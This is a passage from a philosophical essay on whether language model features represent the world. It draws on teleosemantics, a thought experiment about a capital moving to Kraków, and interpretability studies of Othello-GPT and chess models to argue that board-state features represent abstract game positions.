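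*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, uses the same kind of theory but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that models have trouble meeting the condition on selection history. On its view, a pretrained model's features represent co-occurrence statistics, and fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in texts and ratings. The features never represent the world itself, though the paper adds that a model may be able to understand things without features that do.

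Extending the Kraków case by one step shows where the two verdicts differ. The table gives the result of answering "Warsaw" by three standards.

| Stage | Matches likely text | Matches raters' beliefs | Matches the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | yes | yes | yes |
| After the move, when few people know | yes | yes | no |
| The raters know, but most texts are older | yes | no | no |

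At the second stage, raters would reward the false answer, and fine-tuning would reinforce it. We would expect this if the model's task were to match the raters' beliefs.

But the reward model's scores change the model's weights more directly than raters' beliefs do, so if the nearest cause determined the task, the features would represent scores and not beliefs. One could argue that the features still represent facts, since raters' individual mistakes mostly cancel out, as they do in pooled descriptions, and the rewarded answers will therefore mostly be true. This argument is weaker where raters share a mistake, or where they reward a confident tone without checking the answer.

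*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) also stresses that models can access truths about the world only through the people who provide the training data and ratings, who can easily distort those truths. It concludes that models have no principled guarantee of representing the world. Requiring such a guarantee seems too demanding, since a theory of content has to allow for misrepresentation.

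Another objection is that teleosemantics doesn't carry over from animals to language models. *Teleosemantics* explains the theory with monkeys' alarm calls. The call for a leopard means that there is a leopard because monkeys that hear it run into the trees, which helps them survive if there is one. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, argues that such theories became credible by explaining animals without language, which natural selection shaped to feed and flee. Developers select language models for how adequate their language is, so the models get their connection to the world from human raters. This is a real difference, because the only consequence for a model that is wrong about Warsaw is a lower score. Whether it rules out content depends on whether a function has to benefit the system itself. A teacher's marks can train a pupil to name capitals correctly even if the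 pupil gains nothing else from knowing them.

*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* raises a more specific objection, that a model can represent things in the world only if it has functions directed at particular things and its representations help to fulfil them. A general function of giving true answers doesn't by itself give the vector for "Warsaw" the function of tracking where Warsaw is. Someone would have to show that fine-tuning strengthened or preserved the map-like arrangement of city vectors because that arrangement made answers about location more accurate. A first step would be to compare the arrangement, and its effect on such answers, before and after fine-tuning.

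Another approach tries to secure reference through a word's history of use rather than through functions, as Søgaard does for proper names. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) attributes such a view of models' outputs to Mandelkern and Linzen, but warns that it can make reference look too thin. The view is also little help with feature geometry, because "Warsaw" would refer to the same city whatever structure the model used to produce the word.

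### Training without raters

Some training doesn't depend on human ratings. For example, developers can train a model to write code by running its programs and rewarding it when they pass a set of tests. The reward then depends on what the computer does, not on what anyone believes about the program. People still write the tests, but this kind of training makes a stronger case that the model has a function concerning something other than text and belief.

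It does not extend easily to cities. A program that checks an answer about Warsaw's latitude has to compare it with a number that somebody measured and wrote down. Coelho Mollo and Millière see a more direct connection to the physical world in recent robot models, where training preserves some internal states because they help the robot choose actions that bring about a certain result. But those models learn from images and movements rather than text. For systems that combine a language model with tools and code, Coelho Mollo and Millière also ask whether the content belongs to the model or to the whole system.

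Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a prompt can also set a task. In an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, GPT-3 received some colour names with their screen codes, such as red with [255, 0, 0], and had to give the codes for other colours. Success depended on getting those codes right, not just on producing likely text. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, the examples could give the model a temporary function that concerns colours. But the model's weights don't change, so it is unclear what the examples select. They answer that learning from a prompt works much like the adjustment of weights in training. Even if they are right, the function lasts only as long as the prompt, so it could not explain what the colour vectors represent at other times.

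### Choosing a task or doing without success

Researchers could avoid the dispute over training by choosing a task themselves. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has proposed testing whether a model uses the information in an internal state by editing the state and seeing whether performance gets worse on a chosen measure. According to Williams, she is content to stipulate the task and does not look for one that is independent of human interpretation.

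Letting researchers choose the task makes experiments much easier to run. But a researcher who chose "name the capital" would count "Warsaw" as an error after the capital moved to Kraków, while one who chose "predict the text" would not. If only their choice settles the task, there is no fact about which of them is right. That may be acceptable to an engineer who wants to correct a model's answers, but it leaves unanswered what the vectors are about in themselves.

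Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to tying representation to success. A map of Toronto whose compass rose points the wrong way will reliably get its user lost, but it is still a map of Toronto. Yetman instead requires that a representation make some behaviour robust, meaning that the behaviour survives small changes in circumstances. This fits a model that uses the true capitals to imitate someone who is bad at geography, since the model gives false answers reliably and for a reason.

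A defender of Shea's view could reply that the map's past use sets the standard, and that this standard doesn't require success every time. In any case, robustness wouldn't settle whether the relevant correspondence is with the world or with text, because a model that reliably gives the right answers about Warsaw also reliably uses the word "Warsaw" as people do. Yetman stays neutral on that question.

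### Fitting the geometry to the world or to the text

Williams proposes an experiment that could help decide which correspondence explains a model's success. Researchers would edit the geometry of one layer to match the world more closely, separately edit it to match the statistics of text more closely, and compare the effects on the model's success. Success would mean giving more probable continuations for a pretrained model, and more truthful answers for a fine-tuned one. If the model exploits the match with the world, the first edit should help more. Edits that weaken a match should do the most damage when the model exploits that match.

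The experiment needs cases where the patterns in text differ from the facts about the world. Williams suggests Australia and Nigeria, which probably appear more often with Sydney and Lagos than with their capitals, Canberra and Abuja. Nigeria is also a real version of the Kraków case, because it moved its capital from Lagos to Abuja in 1991 and many older texts name Lagos as the capital.

Suppose a layer adds a "capital of" vector to the activation for "Australia", and the result lies between the points for Canberra and Sydney. One edit would shift the "Australia" activation to bring the result closer to Canberra, and a second would shift it equally far to bring the result closer to Sydney. Applying the same procedure to many countries could produce the following results in a pretrained model.

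| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Fitting the world helps prediction more | The model predicts text partly by using the actual capitals |
| Fitting the text helps prediction more | The model relies on how the names are used |
| Both help equally | The edits did not separate the two matches |
| Neither helps, and weakening either match does no harm | The model does not use this geometry for the task |

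If neither edit helped but weakening did harm, the model might simply have been close to its best already.

The test depends heavily on what "the statistics of text" means. If it means raw co-occurrence, "Sydney" may appear near "Australia" more often than "Canberra" does. But after "The capital of Australia is", most texts surely continue with "Canberra", so an edit towards Sydney would make the model worse at prediction as well as less truthful. The edit towards the world would do better almost automatically, and this would show only that the model uses more than raw co-occurrence. If "the statistics of text" instead means which word comes next in each context, those statistics agree with the world about nearly every capital, and the two edits would be almost the same. The test would be most informative in contexts where people often write something false.

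Pretrained models raise a further difficulty because their success consists in predicting text, and a fact that has left no trace in the text can't help them do that. In the Kraków case, before the news spreads, editing the model to treat Kraków as the capital would make its predictions worse, even if it normally uses the actual capitals to predict text. So the experiment has to use facts that show up in text, and then any match with the world can be redescribed as a match with some more complicated pattern in the text. The best reply is probably that the world gives a simpler explanation. The fact that Canberra is Australia's capital would explain the model's success with quizzes, news reports and school essays all at once, whereas a textual explanation would have to cover each separately.

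Common belief could explain success just as simply, however, so researchers would need a third edit, towards what people believe. They could survey people about capitals and focus on the countries that most respondents get wrong. If fitting the facts improved a fine-tuned model's score with raters more than fitting the raters' beliefs did, that would count against the ICML paper's conclusion.

A test using capitals also examines a political relation rather than the map-like arrangement of city vectors. A test of the map could use distances. London probably appears with New York in training text far more often than with Minsk, although Minsk is much closer. One edit would move the vectors for London and Minsk closer together, and the other would do the same for London and New York. The questions should require the model to compare the cities, such as whether a flight from London to Minsk or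 to New York takes longer.

Nobody seems to have published the full experiment. Chen and colleagues came closest when they moved cities towards and away from their true coordinates, but they didn't try fitting the vectors to the text. Williams adds that they scored two pretrained models on whether the answers were true, when by his account they should have measured how probable the answers were. Fitting one model's vectors to the world and to the text, before and after fine-tuning, would also test his claim about training history. If fitting the world helped more than fitting the text, but only after fine-tuning, that would suggest that rewarding true answers was the cause. If it already helped more before fine-tuning, with success measured by prediction alone, the model must have learned to use the match with the world without being rewarded for true answers.

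## Board states in models trained on game transcripts

If a model tracks the board in a game and a researcher changes one square in the model's representation of it, anyone who knows the rules can list the moves that should become legal or illegal. With cities and capitals, it is hard to say what an edit should change.

Most of this research uses Othello, a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A player must place each new disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken straight line between it and another of the player's discs. The player then turns the trapped discs over. The game starts with white discs on D4 and E5 and black discs on E4 and D5, and Black moves first.

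If Black plays D3, the white disc on D4 lies between black discs on D3 and D5, so it turns black. White then has one disc left, on E5, and can trap a black disc by playing C3, C5 or E3. If D4 were still white and the other discs were the same, C3 would trap nothing, but D2, D6 and F4 would each trap a black disc against D4.

| White's move | D4 black (the real position) | D4 white (after the edit) |
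|---|---|---|
| C3 | legal | illegal |
| C5 | legal | legal |
| D2 | illegal | legal |
| D6 | illegal | legal |
| E3 | legal | legal |
| F4 | illegal | legal |

Turning D4 white inside a model should therefore remove C3 from its predictions, add D2, D6 and F4, and leave C5 and E3 alone.

### Learning from lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves such as "D3, C5, …", without giving it the rules or a board. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that a player can fill. The token vectors start out random, so nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to C5. The four central squares, including D4, have no tokens because they are full from the start. They never appear in a transcript, although the colours of their discs affect which moves are legal.

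One version of the model was trained on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, and another on about 110,000 championship games between people. Neither was trained to win. On new games, the most probable move from the version trained on synthetic games was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

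Memorisation cannot explain this result for the model trained on synthetic games. Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, about a quarter of the total, and trained the model again. Its error rate on games that were not in its training data was still only 0.02 per cent.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues then tried to read the board from the model's activations. Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, not much better than the error of about 27 per cent on an untrained network. Using a small neural network as the probe reduced the error to 1.7 per cent. The same kind of probe had an error of over 25 per cent on the untrained network, so it was not computing the board by itself. Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board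 is essentially nonlinear.

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong property. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes trained on these labels reached 99.6 per cent accuracy.

After Black's D3, for example, White is to move, so the black disc on D4 is the opponent's. If White replies with C5, D4 stays black but now belongs to the player to move. A linear probe for "black" would have to reverse how it reads this feature after every move, which it can't do because its weights are fixed. Relative labels also suit the task better, since the rule of trapping the opponent's discs between two of your own then covers both players.

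An accuracy of 99.6 per cent still needs a baseline, because much of the board is easy to predict. Most discs keep the colour they had when a player placed them, at least for a while, and an empty square is simply one that nobody has played. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, fitted predictors to summaries of the moves that recorded which player had placed each disc but did not work out which discs had turned over. For the worked position, such a summary records that Black placed the disc on D3, but not that this turned D4 black. Garg then calculated how much of the remaining gap a probe closes:

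share = (probe − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

| Labels | Baseline without turning discs | Linear probe | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Mine, theirs, empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |

The first probe did worse than the baseline, so its accuracy is no evidence that the model tracks turned discs. The second probe's accuracy is strong evidence that it does. Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white closed 45 per cent of the gap.

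The same method gives weaker results for geography. Counts of short strings of letters in place names predicted coordinates worldwide with an R² of 0.61. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes explained 63 to 77 per cent of the variance that these counts left unexplained for places worldwide and in the US, but for New York City the counts did about as well as the probes.

### Changing one square

To test whether Othello-GPT uses the board state encoded in its activations, Li and colleagues edited the activations until their probe's output changed to a different state for one square. They took the model's N most probable moves, where N was the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted as errors any illegal moves included and any legal moves left out. In the worked position, a model whose predictions didn't change after the edit would make at least two errors, because C3, now illegal, would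 displace a legal move from the top five. Nanda and colleagues repeated the test with a simpler edit, which adds the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations.

| Edit | Average errors without it | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Li: one square, boards that can occur in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li: one square, boards that cannot | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda: change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
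| Nanda: empty a square | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Nanda: remove the "just turned over" feature | 1.69 | 0.49 |

These results are much clearer than those for cities and dates. An edit that merely damaged the model would be very unlikely to produce the right new list of moves. The second row is especially informative because no legal game leads to these boards, so the model can't have learned what usually follows them. The worked edit produces such a board, since Black can't play D3 without turning D4 over.

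The last row concerns a feature that Nanda and colleagues had not expected, which encodes which discs the latest move turned over. Removing this feature for D4 in the worked position should have the same effect as making D4 white. Edits of this kind did work, though less well than the others.

Li and colleagues also used edits to map which squares affect a given prediction. In the synthetic version, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that make the move legal. In the championship version, many other squares mattered, as one would expect if the model had learned how good players choose among legal moves.

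A model does not always use a board state that a probe can read from it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) compares Othello models of different sizes. A linear probe read the board from the first layer of a one-layer model about as well as from the first layer of larger models, but editing the board representation in the one-layer model did not control its moves. In a model with four layers and one attention head per layer, the edits worked about as well as in the full-sized model.

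### A board worked out by local rules

Jennifer Lin and colleagues argued in 2024 that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics". Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, cite one of their examples, a neuron that acts on a single pattern. If a player has just placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". If the whole model works like this, it has no general procedure for following a line of discs, and perhaps nothing that counts as a model of the game.

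Singh and colleagues tested how common such neurons are. They fitted a decision tree to predict each neuron's activity from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In one of the later layers, trees at most four questions deep explained over 70 per cent of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Replacing rule-like neurons with their trees left the model's predictions largely intact, while removing the neurons made the predictions much worse.

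They also switched off only those neurons whose trees matched one pattern, such as a particular diagonal that makes H3 legal. For squares away from the centre, this cut the move's probability to below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 0.8 per cent of those where a different pattern did. The neurons evidently do roughly what their trees describe. But the move usually kept much of its probability, so the model must have other ways of predicting it.

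But a collection of local rules can be exact. In Othello, a move is legal if the square is empty and, in some direction, it is followed by one or more of the opponent's discs and then one of the player's own. There are exactly 960 such patterns, one for each pairing of a playable square with a possible far end of the line. A network could therefore follow the rule perfectly with 960 pattern detectors, which is fewer than the number of neurons in one layer of Othello-GPT.

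These detectors also depend on an encoded board. The neuron for A4 changes the encoded state of three squares, and neurons in later layers respond to the result. So the evidence for local rules mostly concerns how the model computes the board and then the legal moves from it, and doesn't show that the model doesn't encode a board.

There is better evidence for shortcuts late in the game. From about the thirtieth move on, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. By then few squares are empty and many of them are legal moves, so the model may be able to find legal moves with a simpler test. Yet editing the model's internal board in these late positions still reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model seems to use both the board and shortcuts. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*,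 Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that language models generally combine simple heuristics with more sophisticated mechanisms, and that we should ask which of them a model uses for a given task.

### Structure shared between squares and between games

The linear probes use 192 separate directions, three for each square. Nothing in such a list indicates that "D4 is mine" and "D5 is mine" have anything in common. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that has one vector r for each square, one vector f for each of the three states, and a table B computed from the model's activations. The score for square s being in state c is

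score(s, c) = r_s · (B f_c)

This probe also reached 99 per cent accuracy, with 58 per cent as many parameters as the linear probes. The separate directions could be calculated from it almost exactly. A plot of the square vectors shows the rows and columns of the board on a curved surface.

That surface is the closest thing in Othello-GPT to the maps and circles found in language models, but it is weaker evidence than the edits. Li and colleagues plotted the weights of their linear probes and found a jumbled version of the grid even for an untrained network. Some of the layout may therefore come from the games, because neighbouring squares tend to be in related states. Lee and colleagues also used their probe to edit squares and made almost no errors, but they tried many edit strengths for each position, which makes a low error easier to reach.

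In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) asked whether a model trained on two games with different rules represents the board separately for each. In one variant of Othello, only the outermost two discs of a trapped line turn over. In another, trapped discs disappear from the board, and a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs. A probe fitted to ordinary Othello could be used to edit the model's representation of the board in either variant nearly as well as a probe fitted to that variant.

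The same opening moves can lead to different boards under two sets of rules. Chawla and colleagues found that the model's representations differed mainly where the two sets of rules were likely to give different results. They also found a signal in the middle layers that indicated which game was in progress. They could control which rules the model applied to an ambiguous list of moves by changing this signal.

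A third variant kept the rules but gave every square a different token from the one it had in ordinary Othello. The probe directions for the two games were no more alike than random ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.03. After a rotation, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions rotated in the same way. One rotation, which worked at nearly every layer, also turned the activations for an ordinary game into ones from which the model could predict moves in the variant. The arrangement of the board inside the model therefore depends on how the squares relate in play, not on which token names which square.

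In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama-2 and Mistral, on Othello and found that the models learned very similar board features.

### Good predictions from an incoherent model

Predicting legal moves can be easy even without any record of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in over 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

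They propose two stricter tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should allow some continuation, possibly several moves long, after one sequence but not the other. In Othello, for example, the sequences D3, C3, C4 and C4, C3, D3 produce the same board, on which White can play only C5 or E3. A model that tracks the board should predict those two moves after either sequence.

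Li's synthetic model did well on both tests. The championship model did badly, and in most pairs of openings that led to the same board, it treated the two openings differently. Vafa and colleagues also replaced some of each model's moves with other legal ones. The synthetic model went on to play almost perfect games, while the championship model failed immediately.

Models trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan showed the same pattern. They nearly always chose a legal next turn, and a probe could identify the current intersection with at least 91 per cent accuracy. But when the researchers changed 1 per cent of the turns, the share of valid routes from a model trained on shortest paths fell from 99 per cent to about two thirds. A model trained on random routes was affected much less, though it also failed to recognise that many pairs of routes led to the same place.

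Vafa and colleagues infer that models learn more about the underlying structure from random data than from real data. This is uncertain at least for Othello, because the model trained on random games was also trained on nearly 180 times as many games. Training on equal numbers of random and championship games would show whether the randomness or the number of games explains the difference.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) raised a different objection to models trained on random games. They argue that someone who has a model of a domain uses it to learn new things about that domain from few examples. In one experiment, a transformer predicted the orbits of planets almost perfectly, but when they trained it further to predict gravitational forces, its predictions implied a nonsensical law that differed between samples of solar systems.

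For Othello, they randomly labelled each board 0 or 1 and trained the models further on a few labelled games. A model that relies on the board should then give the same label to different games that reach the same board, and should not systematically give the same label to different boards. The scores run from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one.

| Transformer | Same board, same label | Different boards kept apart |
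|---|---|---|
| No earlier training on Othello | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Earlier training on Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Learning to predict Othello moves therefore did not help the transformer with the first requirement and made it worse at the second. In four other types of network, the first score rose and the second fell. All five types tended to merge boards with the same legal next moves. When the researchers trained some of the networks to output the whole board, the boards they produced often contained mistakes but still had the right set of legal moves.

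This need not contradict the probes, which read nearly every square correctly. They show only that the model's activations encode the board, whereas Vafa's test measures whether the model relies on that encoding when it has to learn something new. The activations also contain other information the model could use, such as which disc a player has just placed. It is also somewhat unclear how well these models had learned the game, because the paper gives their rate of legal moves as about 90 per cent in one place and nearly 100 per cent in another.

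The later work only partly answers these objections. Garg's result is strong evidence that Othello-GPT encodes more than the legal next moves, because a linear probe recovers almost the whole board, including squares that make no difference to the next move. MetaOthello shows that a model can apply one representation of the board under several sets of rules, but the model had learned all of those rules in its original training. None of these studies seems to have repeated the test with new tasks. Nearly all of them use models trained on random games, so they don't explain why the championship model failed.

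In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) study three kinds of illegal move. After Black's D3, White might play on the occupied square D4, on an empty square where the move traps nothing, such as A1, or on F6, which would be legal if it were Black's turn. Linear probes on the synthetic model's activations distinguished legal moves from illegal ones, and also distinguished the three kinds of illegal move from each other.

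One detector needs no labelled examples. It measures how far the activations move from one turn to the next, and looks for a point after which these steps become unusually short. An illegal move got a higher score than a legal one about 68 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The best version, which first broke the activations down into simpler features, reached about 75 per cent. So breaking a rule leaves a trace in the activations, but the study did not test whether the model uses it. The model's predictions also get less reliable during a game. The total probability it gives to illegal moves rises to about 7 per cent by the fifty-eighth move, although its most probable move is almost always legal.

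### Chess and the strength of the players

Chess is harder to track than Othello because each kind of piece moves differently and pieces leave their squares. In 2021, Toshniwal and colleagues found that a language model trained on chess transcripts mostly predicted legal moves and appeared to track the board, but they did not examine its internal representations. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), Adam Karvonen trained models to predict the next character in records of real games. Linear probes could read the board from the models' activations, and editing the encoded board changed their moves. Chawla and colleagues cite this as evidence that such representations are not specific to Othello.

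Karvonen's models, trained on millions of games between people, show that a model can learn to encode the board from real games. They might still fail Vafa's tests, as the taxi models did despite good probe scores.

Human games also differ from random games in that the players vary in skill. A beginner is more likely than a master to leave a queen undefended, so judging the player's skill helps predict the next move. Karvonen found that his models' activations contained an estimate of the players' skill, although the transcripts listed only moves. When he shifted the activations in the direction of greater skill, the models won more games.

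Two players of very different strength can reach the same position, so skill is not a property of the board. The model's estimate of skill might only summarise how good the moves have been so far, but a human spectator would judge an unknown player the same way. A model would need a similar estimate in Williams's example of the writer who is bad at geography.

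## What a board-state feature represents

In synthetic Othello, the rules and the moves together determine the position. If m₁, …, m_t are the moves so far, the position is

B_t = F(m₁, …, m_t)

where F applies the rules of Othello to the starting position, one move at a time. Text about Warsaw doesn't determine where Warsaw is in this way, because everyone who wrote it could be mistaken. Nobody described the synthetic games. A program chose legal moves at random and saved them, and no one ever set up a board.

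This makes board features a limiting case. The evidence that a model uses them is much stronger than for cities or colours, since changing one encoded square changes the predicted moves as the rules require. The features also can't merely reflect how people perceive or describe the game, because nobody described it. But the model's input determines the position, so whatever the features might be about is barely separate from the text. An Othello position can't change unless the moves do, whereas Warsaw could move while the text stayed the same. There also can't be an example like the Kraków case, which separates the true answer from the likely one, because in a synthetic game a move can come next exactly when it is legal.

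### Four candidates

| What the feature might represent | When it would be wrong | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A physical board | A disc on that board has the other side up | No support; the synthetic games had no board |
| The abstract position, as the rules define it | It gives D4 the wrong owner for those moves | Strong support |
| A summary of the moves so far | It misstates who played where, or when | Little support, unless the summary amounts to the position |
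| The legal continuations | It treats an illegal move as legal, or the reverse | Some support |

If a player's sleeve turns over the disc on D4 and nobody notices, a feature about that physical board would be wrong, even though it followed correctly from the moves. Synthetic games have no physical board, so a feature in a model trained on them can't be wrong in this way.

A plain record of the moves would distinguish D3, C3, C4 from C4, C3, D3, which lead to the same position. The synthetic model mostly treats such openings alike. It also predicts the right moves after edits that produce boards that no sequence of legal moves could reach, so the edited state can't be an accurate record of moves. It might still be a false record, but it is simpler to suppose that later layers respond to the state of the squares rather than to how it came about. A summary of the moves that ignored their order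 and included every turned disc would just be a representation of the position.

The fourth candidate could mean only the next legal moves, or every sequence of moves up to the end of the game. The best evidence for the narrower version comes from Vafa and colleagues, whose models tended to merge boards with the same legal next moves. But an example from Yetman suggests another interpretation. A map of Toronto that gets only the highways right is still a map of Toronto, and it will serve a driver who uses only highways. Similarly, a model could represent the whole position but be unreliable about squares that don't currently matter.

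Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain why a model learns about such squares at all. After Black's opening move to D3, for example, White's options are the same whether or not there is a disc in the corner at A1. Training can strengthen a feature at a given point in a game in three ways:

- Direct learning: the feature helps to predict the next move.
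- Pre-caching: it helps with later predictions, because attention lets the model draw on earlier activations.
- Circuit sharing: it is useful at other points, and it appears here too because the model applies the same weights at every move.

They retrained an Othello model from the same starting point and added up the three contributions over all of training. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals.

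| Source of the feature | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

Direct learning makes no detectable contribution for squares that don't affect the next moves, but the other two do. The model therefore still encodes these squares, though linear probes decode them less accurately, especially in later layers.

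This counts against the idea that the features represent only the next legal moves. The model encodes a currently irrelevant square mainly because that square matters at other times, so if the feature has a function, it is probably to track the square throughout the game. But all three contributions come from predicting some move, now or later, so training gives no reason to think the features represent the position rather than the full set of possible continuations. These are hard to separate until late in the game, because two different positions will almost always allow different moves at some point. They differ once the board is full, because no moves remain but the colours of the discs still decide who has won.

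### The same transcripts from a different game

In number scrabble, two players take turns to pick digits from 1 to 9, without repeats, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. Exactly eight sets of three digits do so, and they are the rows, columns and diagonals of this magic square:

| 2 | 7 | 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

The move list 5, 9, 2, 8, 6, 4, 7 can describe a game of number scrabble, which the first player wins with 2 + 6 + 7, or a game of noughts and crosses on the magic square, which the same player wins by filling the top row. A model trained on lists like this might develop a feature for "5 is mine", but nothing in the lists could make that feature about the middle square rather than the number five.

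One could also play Othello with 64 labelled cards, each black on one side and white on the other, laid on a table in any order. Each card would need up to eight lists of other cards, one for each direction on the board. One list on the D3 card would read D4, D5, D6, D7, D8. If Black plays D3 when D4 is white and D5 is black, Black turns over D4.

People playing with cards would produce the same transcripts as people playing on a board. A model trained on them in the same way would have the same features, including any grid-like arrangement of the squares, so that arrangement is no evidence that the features are about squares in space. The lists preserve which squares are neighbours and which lie in a line, and anyone could use them to lay out the cards in an eight-by-eight grid. But the lists don't specify the distances between squares, or whether the squares are places at all. The transcripts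 determine how the items are related but not what the items are, as Newman's objection would lead us to expect.

Testing how a model learns new tasks would not help either. Vafa and colleagues' test depends only on which inputs lead to the same state, not on how anyone describes that state. They count this as an advantage, but it also means the test would give identical results for boards and cards.

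A feature can be about squares in space only if something other than the transcripts connects it to them. That connection could come from the games' history, since championship games, for example, are played on real boards. It could also come from use, if someone attached the model to a robot arm that placed the discs and trained the model on the results.

### Playing without a board

A blindfold player hears and announces moves, so their inputs and outputs are much like the model's, but we would still say they are thinking about the board in front of them. They have seen and handled boards, and they could take off the blindfold, find D4 and check its colour. A model trained only on transcripts has no way to connect D4 with a place.

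Two people can play Othello on a walk, without a board. If one of them thinks that D4 is still white after Black opens with D3, they are wrong about the game, even though there are no discs. A state can therefore represent a position, correctly or incorrectly, without representing a physical board, so the model's lack of contact with boards does not rule out content about positions.

The two walkers' agreement to play Othello settles which rules determine the position. The model has made no such agreement, so its training would have to supply the standard. Training does this to some extent by penalising the model for giving probability to illegal moves. The model's inability to state the rules is less of a problem. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, points out that chess grandmasters rely largely on recognising patterns and cannot fully express what they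 know.

### The case for content beyond the transcript

Beckmann and Queloz argue that Othello-GPT has an internal representation of the external board. They borrow a story about a crow that listens through a window while two friends play Othello and call out their moves. The crow starts calling out legal moves too, and the friends find two kinds of seed on its perch, arranged in a grid that matches their game. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

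Beckmann and Queloz also consider a sceptic who says that decoding a board is not enough. A suitable classifier could find jet streams in a climate model even if no variable in the model stands for a jet stream. They reply that linear probes would fail if the model had not organised the information in a simple form. This answers the sceptic fairly well, but it concerns the format of the information and not its target. They add that the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, whereas an ordinary program might store the squares at unrelated memory addresses. But the card game would produce the same layout, and they acknowledge that they have not shown that the model uses this layout. Their strongest evidence comes from editing the encoded board, which supports the claim that the feature represents a position, but not that it represents a physical board. The crow story blurs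 this difference because the friends do have a board. If the crow were instead listening to a loudspeaker reading out randomly generated games, rearranging the seeds would still change its calls, but there would be no board for the seeds to match.

Freeborn reaches a similar conclusion from a definition of systematic understanding. On his definition, a system understands a property of something if it contains an adequate model of it, tracks the property without memorising, has "bridge principles" that connect the model to the thing, and can use the model to make predictions. He thinks Othello-GPT meets all four conditions for the state of the board. One of the bridge principles is the convention that each token stands for a square.

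The convention that each token stands for a square can't settle what the features are about, since a convention that each token stands for a card would work equally well. Freeborn requires bridge principles to belong to the system and operate automatically, so an observer can't supply them afterwards. The software matches each token with a label such as "D3", but only people who read the label take it to name a square. Freeborn sets aside the general problem of what makes a state about something. His account gives good reasons to say that the model understands the structure of Othello, but leaves open whether the model's features represent squares.

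### The case against

An opponent of distal content can use Williams's standard to argue that Othello-GPT's task is to continue transcripts, and that its features succeed because they sort transcripts by which moves can come next. The match with a board would then be a by-product of that sorting.

This argument is convincing for physical boards but less so for positions. For most of the game, sorting transcripts by everything that can follow is the same as sorting them by position, so the opponent has only redescribed nearly the same structure, without finding a rival that explains the success better. One can still object that the content is proximal, because a position is a property of the transcript under the rules, much as being plural is a property of a sentence's subject.

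The causal history of the features, which matters on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of content, is another reason for doubt. For synthetic games, this history goes back to a program that must have kept some record of the position to choose legal moves. The features could therefore be about that record, which is outside the transcript but is itself data in a computer's memory. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss an older example of a world that exists as data, the virtual blocks that the program SHRDLU moved on command in the late 1960s. SHRDLU's programmers specified which words stood for which blocks, whereas nobody specified what Othello-GPT's features stand for.

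On balance, the evidence favours the view that a board-state feature represents the abstract position of the game. The position is distal only in a weak sense, because it goes beyond individual tokens and their frequencies but is still determined by the moves and rules.

### Records of real games

People record human chess games while playing or watching them, so the records can be wrong. Suppose White moves a knight from g1 to f3, but the scorekeeper writes h3. If a model's features put the knight on h3, they are right about the record but wrong about the game.

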